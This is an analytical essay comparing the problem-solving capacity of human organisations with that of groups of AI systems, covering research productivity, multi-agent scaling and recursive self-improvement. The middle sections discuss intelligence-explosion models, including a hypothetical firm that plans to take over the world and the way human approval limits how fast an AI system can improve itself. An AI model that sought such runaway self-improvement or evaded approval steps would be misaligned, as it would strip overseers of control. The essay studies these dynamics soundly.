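As a group grows, the number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a formula the software engineer Fred Brooks used in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers can delay a late project further. Even if each pair talks for only five minutes a week, the conversations soon take up an impractical amount of time as the group grows.

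| People | Pairs | Time each person spends talking per week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 minutes |
| 100 | 4,950 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| 500 | 124,750 | 41 hours 35 minutes |

Organisations keep down the number of pairs who need to communicate by limiting who talks to whom. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs falls from 4,950 to 495. But a fact that one team knows and another needs then has to pass through two leaders, either of whom may not see why it matters. Managers can reduce the communication needed, but they usually lose some information by doing so.

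The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West have studied how size affects output in companies and cities. They use the equation Y = Y₀ × N^β, where Y is output, N is the number of people and Y₀ is a constant. If β is less than 1 (sublinear scaling), output per person falls as the number of people grows. With a β of 0.9, for example, it falls by about 7% when the number of people doubles. If β is more than 1 (superlinear scaling), output per person rises, by about 11% per doubling with a β of 1.15. In data on more than 23,000 publicly traded companies, Bettencourt and West found sublinear scaling, with profit per employee falling as companies grew. West attributes this to bureaucracy. Cities scaled superlinearly on measures such as income and patents.

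These results are only rough evidence about problem-solving. A large company may earn less per employee because it has moved into low-margin businesses, not because its staff think less well together. Cities attract educated and ambitious people, so some of their advantage comes from who moves there. Cities also depend on farms, roads and factories elsewhere, and counting the people who work there would reduce the apparent gain from size.

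Still, the contrast matters when choosing which human group to compare with AI. In some ways, a research field is more like a city than a company. Nobody manages number theory, and number theorists can seek out whichever collaborators they need. A field may therefore avoid some of the drawbacks of bureaucracy, though its members also duplicate one another's work because no manager prevents it.

### Could people form a superintelligent corporation?

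In a brief reply to Grace's essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute denied that combining humans can produce a superintelligent corporation. He added that if it could, he would want someone to give the corporation good values.

Soares did not explain his reasons, but a reader who commented on AI Impacts' article argued for the same view. When a modern chess program makes a strange move, even a grandmaster should assume that the move is good, but nobody should trust a corporation's decisions that far. Share prices often rise immediately after a company sacks its chief executive, as though many investors had known for years that the company was making a mistake. The commenter concluded that corporations are not superintelligences, because outsiders can see how to do better.

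The argument does show that corporations waste much of what people know. But it sets a very high standard, since an investor who correctly spots a bad chief executive still could not design the company's jet engines. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, for instance, requires a system to outperform very large groups of experts but allows it to make mistakes that anyone could notice.

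Soares's claim is more persuasive as a point about what adding people can achieve by itself. With a β of 0.9, a company a thousand times larger than another would produce about 500 times as much. For a task such as reading every paper on a disease, that extra volume may be what matters. But a thousand people who each fail to see how to prove a theorem may also fail together. Existing corporations therefore give little reason to expect that adding staff would make them superhuman at everything. They are weaker evidence about kinds of organisation that people have not yet tried, or about companies whose staff all use AI.

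### More people, more productive people and better organisation

Human organisations can solve more problems by adding people, using better tools or organising their work better. Imagine a laboratory in which ten people produce 20 useful results a year. If it hires ten more people and produces 36 results, its total output rises but its output per person falls from 2 to 1.8. If the original ten instead buy a better microscope and produce 30 results, the tool has raised both total output and output per person. If they buy no new equipment but start keeping a shared record of failed experiments, and produce 24 results, the gain comes from better organisation.

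Research teams have grown. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) analysed about 20 million papers and 2 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Team papers also received more citations than solo papers, and this advantage increased over time.

Research teams may be growing because people have become better at working together, helped by cheap travel and email. Another possible reason is that researchers have less choice about it. Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that researchers face a growing "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has more to learn before adding to it, and so has to study for longer and specialise more narrowly. In line with this, Jones found that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and that research teams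 were growing. If he is right, accumulated knowledge makes a society more capable but also makes further progress harder, and larger teams could be a way of keeping up rather than a sign of better organisation.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on the productivity of research comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

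growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep an industry growing at a fixed percentage every year, and twice as many could double that growth rate.

Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate of about 35% a year has been fairly steady since 1971. To measure the research effort behind it, they added up research spending by 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided the total by the wages of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate did not rise, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

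The size of the fall depends on which spending counts as chip research. The most conservative measure gives a factor of 8. Counting only Intel gives a factor of 347, but Intel's growth distorts that figure, because the company had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Bloom and colleagues found declines elsewhere too. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. In a sample of US firms, it fell by about 10% a year on average. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

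Bloom and colleagues count ideas in percentages, so their finding doesn't show that researchers are achieving less than they used to. An idea that makes chips 1% denser counts the same in 1971 as in 2014, although 1% of a modern chip is far more transistors. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so each unit of research added more than 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

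For a comparison with AI, percentages are nonetheless more useful, because the side that grows by the larger percentage each year eventually gets ahead. Chip designers sustained improvement of 35% a year only by increasing their research effort by nearly 7% a year. Hiring can't sustain that increase for ever, since an 18-fold rise every four decades would eventually require more researchers than there are people. To keep improving at the same rate, people would need more output per researcher, from tools or better organisation.

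The figures do not measure how well research is organised. Productivity might fall because the remaining problems are harder, or because more researchers duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues consider a version in which useful effort is S^λ, where S is the number of researchers and duplication makes λ less than 1. If λ is 3/4, the 18-fold rise in effort for Moore's law becomes roughly a ninefold rise in useful effort. That much duplication would still leave most of the decline in productivity unexplained.

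A blog post on Evans and colleagues' essay, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, cites diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. It raises the possibility that collective intelligence and "collective stupidity" may now cancel out, leaving people and AI agents with the same limit. But Moore's law shows that diminishing returns don't have to stop progress. Chips improved at a steady rate for more than forty years, even as returns to effort fell, because effort grew.

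### Disputes over the decline

Other economists doubt that ideas are the problem. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that US firms have been getting more patents per unit of research. Firms with faster patent growth still tend to have faster productivity growth, but the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that the problem lies in markets, because researchers produce valuable inventions at historical rates but innovative firms now struggle to commercialise them and win market share.

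Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because companies can file more of them without inventing more. But Fort and colleagues' result matters for the comparison with AI. If laboratories are as inventive as ever but the economy makes worse use of their inventions, the problem lies in institutions outside the laboratory, and better organisation could in principle fix it without making research itself more productive.

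Scientists have a similar dispute about whether papers are becoming less disruptive. *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) measures a paper's disruptiveness by how often later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. By that measure, the average paper has become much less disruptive since 1945. Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that much of the decline comes from faulty records. A paper whose reference list is missing from the database automatically gets the highest possible score, and older papers are more likely to have missing lists. Park and colleagues maintain that the decline remains after correcting for this. Even if it does, it would not by itself show that science is getting worse at solving problems, because a field whose members build steadily on earlier results might be well organised.

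### Where organisation has improved

Forecasting provides unusually clean evidence that better organisation can improve human judgement. From 2011 to 2015, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers predicted world events in a tournament funded by US intelligence agencies. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training in probability, which improved the volunteers' accuracy by roughly a tenth. Volunteers working in teams also did better than those working alone.

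The project also improved the pooling by giving more weight to people with good records, then pushing the average further towards 0% or 100%. The second step makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. If five people each think an event is 70% likely, each for a different reason, someone who knew all five reasons would be more confident than any of them. The forecasters were the same kind of people as before, with much the same information, so these gains came from training and organisation. The gains were also mostly one-off, because a group that adopts a better method of averaging can't expect it to add another tenth every year.

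Mathematicians have also experimented with organisation. In 2009 Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help prove a theorem. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments and found a proof. This was the first Polymath project, and several later ones stalled. In 2024 Terence Tao started a larger collaboration, the Equational Theories Project, to work out which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others, a total of about 22 million questions. Participants wrote their proofs in Lean, which checks them automatically, so the organisers could accept contributions from strangers without checking each argument by hand. Automatic checking removes one of the main difficulties of working in a large group, deciding whom to trust. It works far better in mathematics than in fields where people can test an answer only by experiment.

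### What AI tools have added so far

AI tools are the newest source of improvement in human problem-solving. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists said that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of this time back into research.

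If AI saves a scientist seven hours on work that used to take forty, the scientist can do about 21% more in the same time. Research productivity in the US economy has fallen by 5% a year, so a single gain of that size would make up for less than four years of decline. AI would have a larger long-run effect if it kept improving research methods, so that gains came every year. Codreanu and colleagues discuss this possibility as "an invention of a method of invention".

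The true time saving may be smaller. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. People also do not always estimate accurately how much time a tool saves them.

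Other evidence points to faster work on individual tasks. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) cites internal measurements at OpenAI, where staff are contributing code faster and running a record number of experiments per active experimenter. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a task required more expertise. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they were not a neutral sample because they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

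Doing research tasks faster does not necessarily produce more discoveries. In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, about 44% of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. If a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test eight, its backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses to twenty and nothing else changes, the laboratory still tests eight, and its backlog grows by twelve a month.

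A longer backlog of hypotheses can still be useful, because a laboratory that picks the best eight out of twenty should make more discoveries than one that picks the best eight out of ten, provided it can tell which are best. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* treats selection as a central problem for AI-assisted science, and proposes choosing hypotheses by their plausibility, the cost of testing them and how much uncertainty a result would remove. Selection depends partly on how research is organised. A university department might need to share equipment between groups, or let someone other than the person who proposed a hypothesis decide whether to test it.

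AI tools could also make pooling less effective. Scientists in the survey reported both more insights from other fields and a shift towards safer questions. If thousands of researchers ask the same few models which idea to pursue, each may choose better than before, but they may also all miss the same things. Adding more researchers would then do little to correct the error, just as adding more voters does little if they have all read the same false news report.

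## Why might groups of AI systems improve faster than groups of people?

An engineering company that wants to double its output has to find more engineers, teach them the job and manage a larger staff. A company whose engineers are AI agents can copy an agent that already works well and run the copies on more computers. Genewein and colleagues list several such advantages of digital over biological intelligence, and argue that all of them grow with computing power. They expect AI to gain disproportionately from faster computers, although people also gain, for example by analysing more data.

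### What digital workers save

An organisation spends less time waiting when its members work faster. At 250 words a minute, a person needs almost seven hours to read a 100,000-word book, while a language model can read several books in seconds. If ten people review a design in turn and each takes two days, the reviews take twenty days. Ten AI reviewers that took five minutes each would finish in 50 minutes.

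A hospital that wants ten more heart surgeons has to train each of them for many years, but a developer can train a model once and run as many copies as its computers allow. If the developer copies the model's memory as well as its program, the copies also start with everything the original learned on the job. Exact copying also avoids the errors that build up when people teach one another, and it preserves knowledge that would be lost when a human expert retires.

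Copies can also share what they learn later. A salesperson who discovers that customers hate a certain pitch may never tell colleagues in other cities, who go on using it. Digital agents can store their experiences for others to replay. Copies of the same model can work on different tasks and then average the changes that each task makes to the model's internal settings, so that every copy learns from every task. Genewein and colleagues caution that an agent can't always learn from another's experience just by watching it. For example, a system that studies recordings of a good driver might notice that a dashboard light comes on whenever the car slows down, and conclude that it should brake when it sees the light.

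Faster communication lets a group become much larger before talking leaves too little time for work, even though the number of pairs of members still grows just as fast with group size. In a group of 500 people, talking to every other member for five minutes a week would take each person about 41 hours. If two AI agents could exchange the same information in one second, each agent would spend about eight minutes a week.

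Finally, an AI workforce can grow or shrink within hours. A company that recruits a thousand people for a three-month project may spend longer hiring them than the project lasts, and then has to dismiss them. If enough computers are available, the same company can start a thousand AI agents in the morning, pause them at night and resume them without loss. A developer whose chips are all busy can immediately move agents between projects, but it cannot enlarge its total workforce until somebody builds more data centres or reduces the computing power each agent needs.

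### What a thousand copies have in common

A thousand copies of one model have the same blind spots, so asking all of them is much less useful than asking a thousand people with different backgrounds. Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors.

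Specialisation among copies is also shallow. Telling one copy to act as a chemist and another to act as a lawyer changes what each focuses on, but both have the same knowledge, whereas a human chemist and lawyer have spent years learning different things. Developers can produce deeper specialists by training copies separately, and Genewein and colleagues expect AI societies to do this quickly by simulating many lifetimes of experience. But the developer has to pay for the extra training, and the specialists can't pool their learning as easily as identical copies can.

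Limited communication may even have helped people. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that because people can share only a little of what they think, they have had to develop compact concepts and detailed models of one another's minds. Machines that can exchange everything might not need such concepts and might never form them. Training on human writing seems to give models many of these concepts anyway, though perhaps not all.

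### Do more agents do better?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teams of agents outperform a single agent with the same tools and budget of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The researchers compared five arrangements: a single agent, several agents working separately, several under a coordinator, several talking as equals, and a mixture of the last two. They tried these with three families of models on four kinds of task, for a total of 180 configurations.

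The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could examine different parts of a question at once, teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On web searches, teams of equals did 9% better, while teams with a coordinator gained almost nothing. On a planning task in which every step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents in teams used tokens to message each other that a single agent could have used on the problem. Adding agents also tended to help little or do harm on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

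The main attraction of AI teams may be that they can use a much larger budget than a single agent, although a fixed budget is a fair test of whether teamwork is efficient. Anthropic's 2025 article *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that splits a question among several others, which search in parallel. The system beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own research tests. It also used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and early versions sometimes started fifty agents to answer a simple question. On a test of web searching, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the system's advantage may therefore come from doing more work rather than from organising it well.

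In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how sixteen AI agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run, for about $20,000. The agents worked well in parallel while they had hundreds of separate tests to pass. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which was one huge task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so fifteen of them added nothing. Carlini got them working in parallel again by using an existing compiler for most of the kernel's files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part.

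Like human teams, groups of fast, identical AI systems still need someone to divide up the job, and some jobs can't be divided. These studies used models from 2025 and early 2026, and better models may coordinate better. But a better model is also more likely to manage the task alone, which leaves less for a team to add.

### Can a firm's gains compound too?

The main reason to expect AI's advantage to keep growing is recursive improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next. Organisations do something similar. Chip companies, for example, use computers to design chips, and the new chips go into the computers that design the next ones.

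In 2008 Robin Hanson used this similarity to question the idea of an intelligence explosion. He imagined a start-up called UberTool that plans to develop tools that improve one another, and to keep them to itself until they are good enough for it to take over the world. Hanson asked why an investor who doubts this plan should believe the same story about AI. He compared UberTool with the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, which did not take over the world even though it built tools to make itself better at building tools.

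Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. A mouse makes a researcher a little more productive but doesn't improve the researcher's brain, which the work mostly depends on. If a fifth of a project's time is spent on thinking that no tool can speed up, even perfect tools could make the project only five times faster. An AI system that can redesign the part of itself that thinks does not have this limit, although it may have others, such as experiments that take a certain time no matter who runs them.

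Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) later recast the disagreement as a question about how much thinking power a system gains when it uses what it has to improve itself. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many new fissions each fission causes. If each unit of improvement leads to another 0.8 units, the total levels off at five times the first gain. If it leads to 1.1 units, the fiftieth gain is more than a hundred times as large as the first, and nothing within the process stops it from continuing.

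The same question applies to a firm, whose returns depend on hiring, training and equipment. Evidence that research productivity falls as fields advance suggests that human organisations often get less than one unit back unless they also hire more researchers. But falling returns would affect AI researchers too, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on whether AI has some extra source of gain that outweighs them.

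### Where the extra growth could come from

Growth economics provides one candidate. The philosopher Toby Ord explains it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), starting from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. Duplicated work again makes λ less than 1. A positive β means ideas get harder to find.

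If a human organisation has a fixed number of researchers, progress depends on A^(1−β). This is less than proportional to A, so growth is slower than exponential. If AI does the research instead, and A is the efficiency of its software, the amount of labour is the available computing power times A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the equation raises the exponent from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, for example, the exponent is 0.5 for the human organisation and 1.25 for the AI one. If the exponent is above 1, growth speeds up until A reaches infinity at a definite date in the model, which mathematicians call a singularity.

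The two groups in this example are equally wasteful and face equally hard problems, but a better idea immediately increases the number of AI researchers and not the number of human ones. Better technology did help the human population grow over centuries, and with it the number of researchers, but children take decades to grow up. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of efficiency rather than intelligence, since the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He thinks it may still be a useful lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

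Ord also shows that this equation makes a singularity look too easy to reach, because it assumes that improvements feed back instantly. In practice, developers need time to design, train and deploy the next model. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum above zero, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite.

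A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, all the rounds fit into four years. If the nth round instead takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity, however large the gain in each round. Ord considers it highly unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

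Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity, so the absence of a singularity would be little comfort to an organisation hoping to keep up. Suppose a system's ability increases by its own square every six months. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million within two and a half years. Each generation still takes six months, and the ability is always finite.

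Similar returns could also have very different effects in a firm and an AI system partly because each round of improvement takes a different amount of time. In the first nuclear reactor, as Yudkowsky recounts, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Doubling at 0.06% per round takes about 1,155 rounds, so each round lasted roughly a tenth of a second. A firm that improved by 0.06% in each annual review would need more than a thousand years to double its performance. AI developers may take months to train a large model, but they can change the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in much less time. If people have to approve each change, each round takes at least as long as their approval.

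### How quickly is the AI workforce growing?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse put the growth of global research effort at less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. If human cognitive labour grows by 4% a year, AI's would grow by at least 2,000%, or about 21-fold.

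At that rate, AI systems that do the work of 1,000 researchers today would do the work of about nine million in three years, while a human workforce of ten million would grow to just over eleven million. Because the AI workforce would grow from a negligible size to nearly that of the human workforce, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect total research effort to accelerate sharply once AI's share becomes substantial. They argue that this acceleration would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, though fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would gain less.

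Their estimate measures labour, not problems solved. Nine million copies may duplicate one another's work, as Carlini's sixteen agents did. The estimate also assumes that AI can do a researcher's whole job. If it can do only nine-tenths, people still have to do the rest, and the size of the AI workforce matters much less.

### A race between two growth rates

Genewein and colleagues measure growth in "effective compute", which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient software. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold, and the computing power that software needs for the same result falls to a third. Together these give about elevenfold growth a year, which they round down to ten. They think the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

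Now suppose that AI starts with a thousandth of an organisation's problem-solving capacity. Effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the organisation improves by 5% a year. If AI's capacity rises as computing power to the power α, it multiplies by 10^α each year. AI then catches up after

t = 3 ÷ (α − 0.021) years.

The 3 is the logarithm of the organisation's thousandfold lead, and 0.021 is the logarithm of its annual growth factor, 1.05.

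| Exponent α | AI's capacity each year | Years until AI catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | 6 |
| 0.3 | × 2 | 11 |
| 0.1 | × 1.26 | 38 |
| 0.05 | × 1.12 | 104 |
| 0.02 | × 1.05 | never |

With an exponent of 1, the organisation's thousandfold lead lasts three years. AI never catches up if the exponent is below about 0.02, even though its computing power grows tenfold every year. The size of the initial lead matters less than the exponent. If the organisation starts a million times ahead instead of a thousand, the times in the table double.

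The lower rows overstate AI's prospects, because computing power could not keep growing tenfold every year for 38 years. If that growth lasted one more decade and then stopped, effective compute would rise ten-billionfold. AI would have to make up the thousandfold lead plus the organisation's own ten years of improvement, which requires an exponent of at least 0.32. A sceptic who expects computing power to stop growing soon therefore needs to show only that the exponent is moderate, not that it is close to zero.

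### What is the exponent?

The exponent depends on the kind of work. It is close to 1 for a job that splits into independent parts, such as checking a million documents for errors, because twice as many agents can check twice as many documents. For the planning task in Kim, Gu and colleagues' study, spreading the work across more agents made the results worse.

Repeated attempts at a problem fall in between. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave a model many attempts to fix each of a set of real software faults and counted a fault as fixed if any attempt worked. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. That is about 3.5 times as many for 250 times the computing power, an exponent of roughly 0.23. This method needs a reliable way to recognise the successful attempt. The exponent must fall towards zero as the success rate approaches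 100%.

Larger training runs give models abilities that repeated attempts cannot. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's error in predicting text falls roughly as the 0.05 power of the computing power used to train it. This is a slow decline, but a small improvement in predicting text can make the difference between a model that cannot do arithmetic and one that can.

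Ord's discussion of chess shows why measuring ability can't settle the question by itself. Chess programs have improved roughly steadily in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so a 400-point gain makes the odds ten times as good. If a tenfold increase in computing power added 200 points, for instance, the odds would improve about threefold, in proportion to the square root of computing power. Exponential growth in computing power would then produce steady progress in ratings and exponential progress in odds, and both descriptions would be correct.

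The most useful way to compare AI systems with organisations is by the amount of human effort needed to get the same result. If one model does the work of ten engineers and its successor does the work of a hundred, capacity has risen tenfold for an employer's purposes. This measure fails on problems that AI can solve but no number of engineers could, because AI's capacity would then be infinite by definition. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether continued exponential growth in effective compute will produce linear progress in ability, exponential progress or something in between.

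### What if the organisation uses the same AI?

The example so far assumes that the organisation doesn't use AI. Suppose instead that a fraction s of each year's growth in AI's capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale, passes to the organisation through better tools. AI then catches up after 3 ÷ (α(1 − s) − 0.021) years. With an exponent of 1 and half the growth passing through, AI takes six years to catch up instead of three. If nine-tenths passes through, it takes 38 years, and above about 98% it never catches up. The organisation can therefore stay ahead for a long time only if the value of its people's contribution grows almost as fast as AI's capacity.

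Another organisation might run the AI alongside its staff and add up what each produces. With an exponent of 1, this organisation never falls behind the AI alone, because its total also includes its staff's work. But its staff supply only about half of that total after three years, and little more than 1% after five. In the first organisation, by contrast, AI makes people more productive.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

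The best evidence on recursive improvement in practice comes from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 examining the company's research. It saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

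The public part of the estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

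METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. On that estimate, if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help. Employees report much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) says that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gives these informal polls very little weight, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. A programmer who writes code twelve times as quickly may still have to wait for a training run.

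Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety research and improving its models' abilities. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

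Anthropic's own estimates have moved in the same direction. In August the company published a document saying that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In November Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling plausibly due to AI. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that current progress had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

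Reasoning training is another possible explanation for the faster rise in scores. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of ability, but found no acceleration on a fourth.

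METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its claim that AI is now the main cause relies more heavily on evidence that it could not publish. If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling is a one-off change and is little evidence for or against recursive improvement. If METR is right, the doubling shows that AI can speed up AI research, but not that the acceleration will compound. A company that stays at twice its old speed makes six years' worth of progress in three years. If its speed kept doubling every year, it would make two, four and then eight years' worth, or fourteen in all.

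The assessment also mostly describes AI helping a human organisation rather than replacing it. Employees told METR that AI helps mainly by assisting researchers, though fully autonomous contributions may soon matter more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is much weaker at choosing goals. So for now, AI is making one human organisation faster, which also speeds the arrival of systems that might not need its researchers.

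### How soon?

Forecasters disagree about what will happen when AI takes over more of the research. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

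The researcher Ege Erdil expects progress to take longer. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. In earlier essays for Epoch AI, Erdil argued that AI research needs computing power to run experiments as well as researchers to think of them, so a sudden increase in the number of AI researchers would speed it up less than proportionally.

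Both forecasts compare AI with individual experts. AI would need longer to overtake a whole research field, and how much longer depends on the same dispute. It might take only months if AI research keeps speeding itself up, as the AI Futures Project expects. If Erdil is right about experiments, the field could have years to use the new systems before AI overtakes it.

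## Does adding people to an AI system still improve the result?

A research field that adopts each new AI system as it appears will stay ahead of AI working alone only if its people improve the result. Experiments on this question use two standards. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Human-AI synergy means that people and AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60% of cases correctly, an AI system 80%, and the two together 75%. The AI has augmented the doctor, but there is no synergy because the AI alone would diagnose more cases correctly.

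Augmentation is common because it is easy to achieve. The doctor could do it by sometimes copying the AI's answer. For synergy, the pair must keep almost all of the stronger partner's correct answers and fix some of its mistakes. When the AI is the stronger partner, synergy means that adding the person improves on the AI's result.

### Pairs usually beat the person but not the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.64, but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher, by 0.23. An effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

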